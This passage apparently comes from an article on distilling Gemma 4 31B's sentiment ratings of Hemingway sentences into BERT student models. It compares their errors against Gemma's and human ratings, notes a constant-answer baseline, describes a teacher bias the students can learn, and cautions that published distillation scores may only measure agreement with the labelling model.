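|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| BERT-base | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| BERT-medium | 1.08 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| BERT-small | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| BERT-mini | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
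| Always answering 5 | – | 0.60 | 1.96 | – |

Of the five models, BERT-large reproduced Gemma's ratings best by a clear margin, and BERT-small came fourth. Against people's ratings, however, BERT-small had the lowest error and BERT-large had the highest by a very small margin. A developer who tested only on Gemma's ratings would not have discovered this.

That reversal matters less than it seems to, because overall error is a poor measure here. People rated 84% of the Hemingway sentences close to neutral, so a program that always answers 5 has a lower error than every model, including Gemma. Students that keep their scores near the middle do well for the same reason. When the students were ranked by how well they ordered the sentences from sadder to happier, they finished in the same order as in the test against Gemma. How well a student imitated Gemma was therefore a good guide to how well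 it could tell happier sentences from sadder ones, but not to how close its scores would be to people's.

The 305 sentences that people rated below 4 or above 6 are more informative about the scores themselves. BERT-base was off by 0.73 points on these and Gemma by 1.12, so the student was more accurate than its teacher. One possible reason is that the students' scores are averages over the possible ratings, which makes them less extreme than Gemma's. A test against Gemma's ratings would have counted every improvement on them as an error. The evidence comes from one short novel and one training run for each student, so the ranking of the students could change on other books.

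Suslov and Hashimoto also noticed that Gemma gave overly negative scores to sentences about violence, death or crime, even when the story made them positive. A student model can learn this bias, which would raise its score on a test against Gemma's ratings.

Many published scores for distilled models may measure agreement with the model that labelled the texts rather than with human readers. The best of the small Polish models that Langner and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.92 for "positive" and 0.43 for "calm". DeepSeek-V3 labelled the texts, and the scores appear to measure agreement with those labels, so they don't show how often a Polish reader would find the same texts positive or calm.
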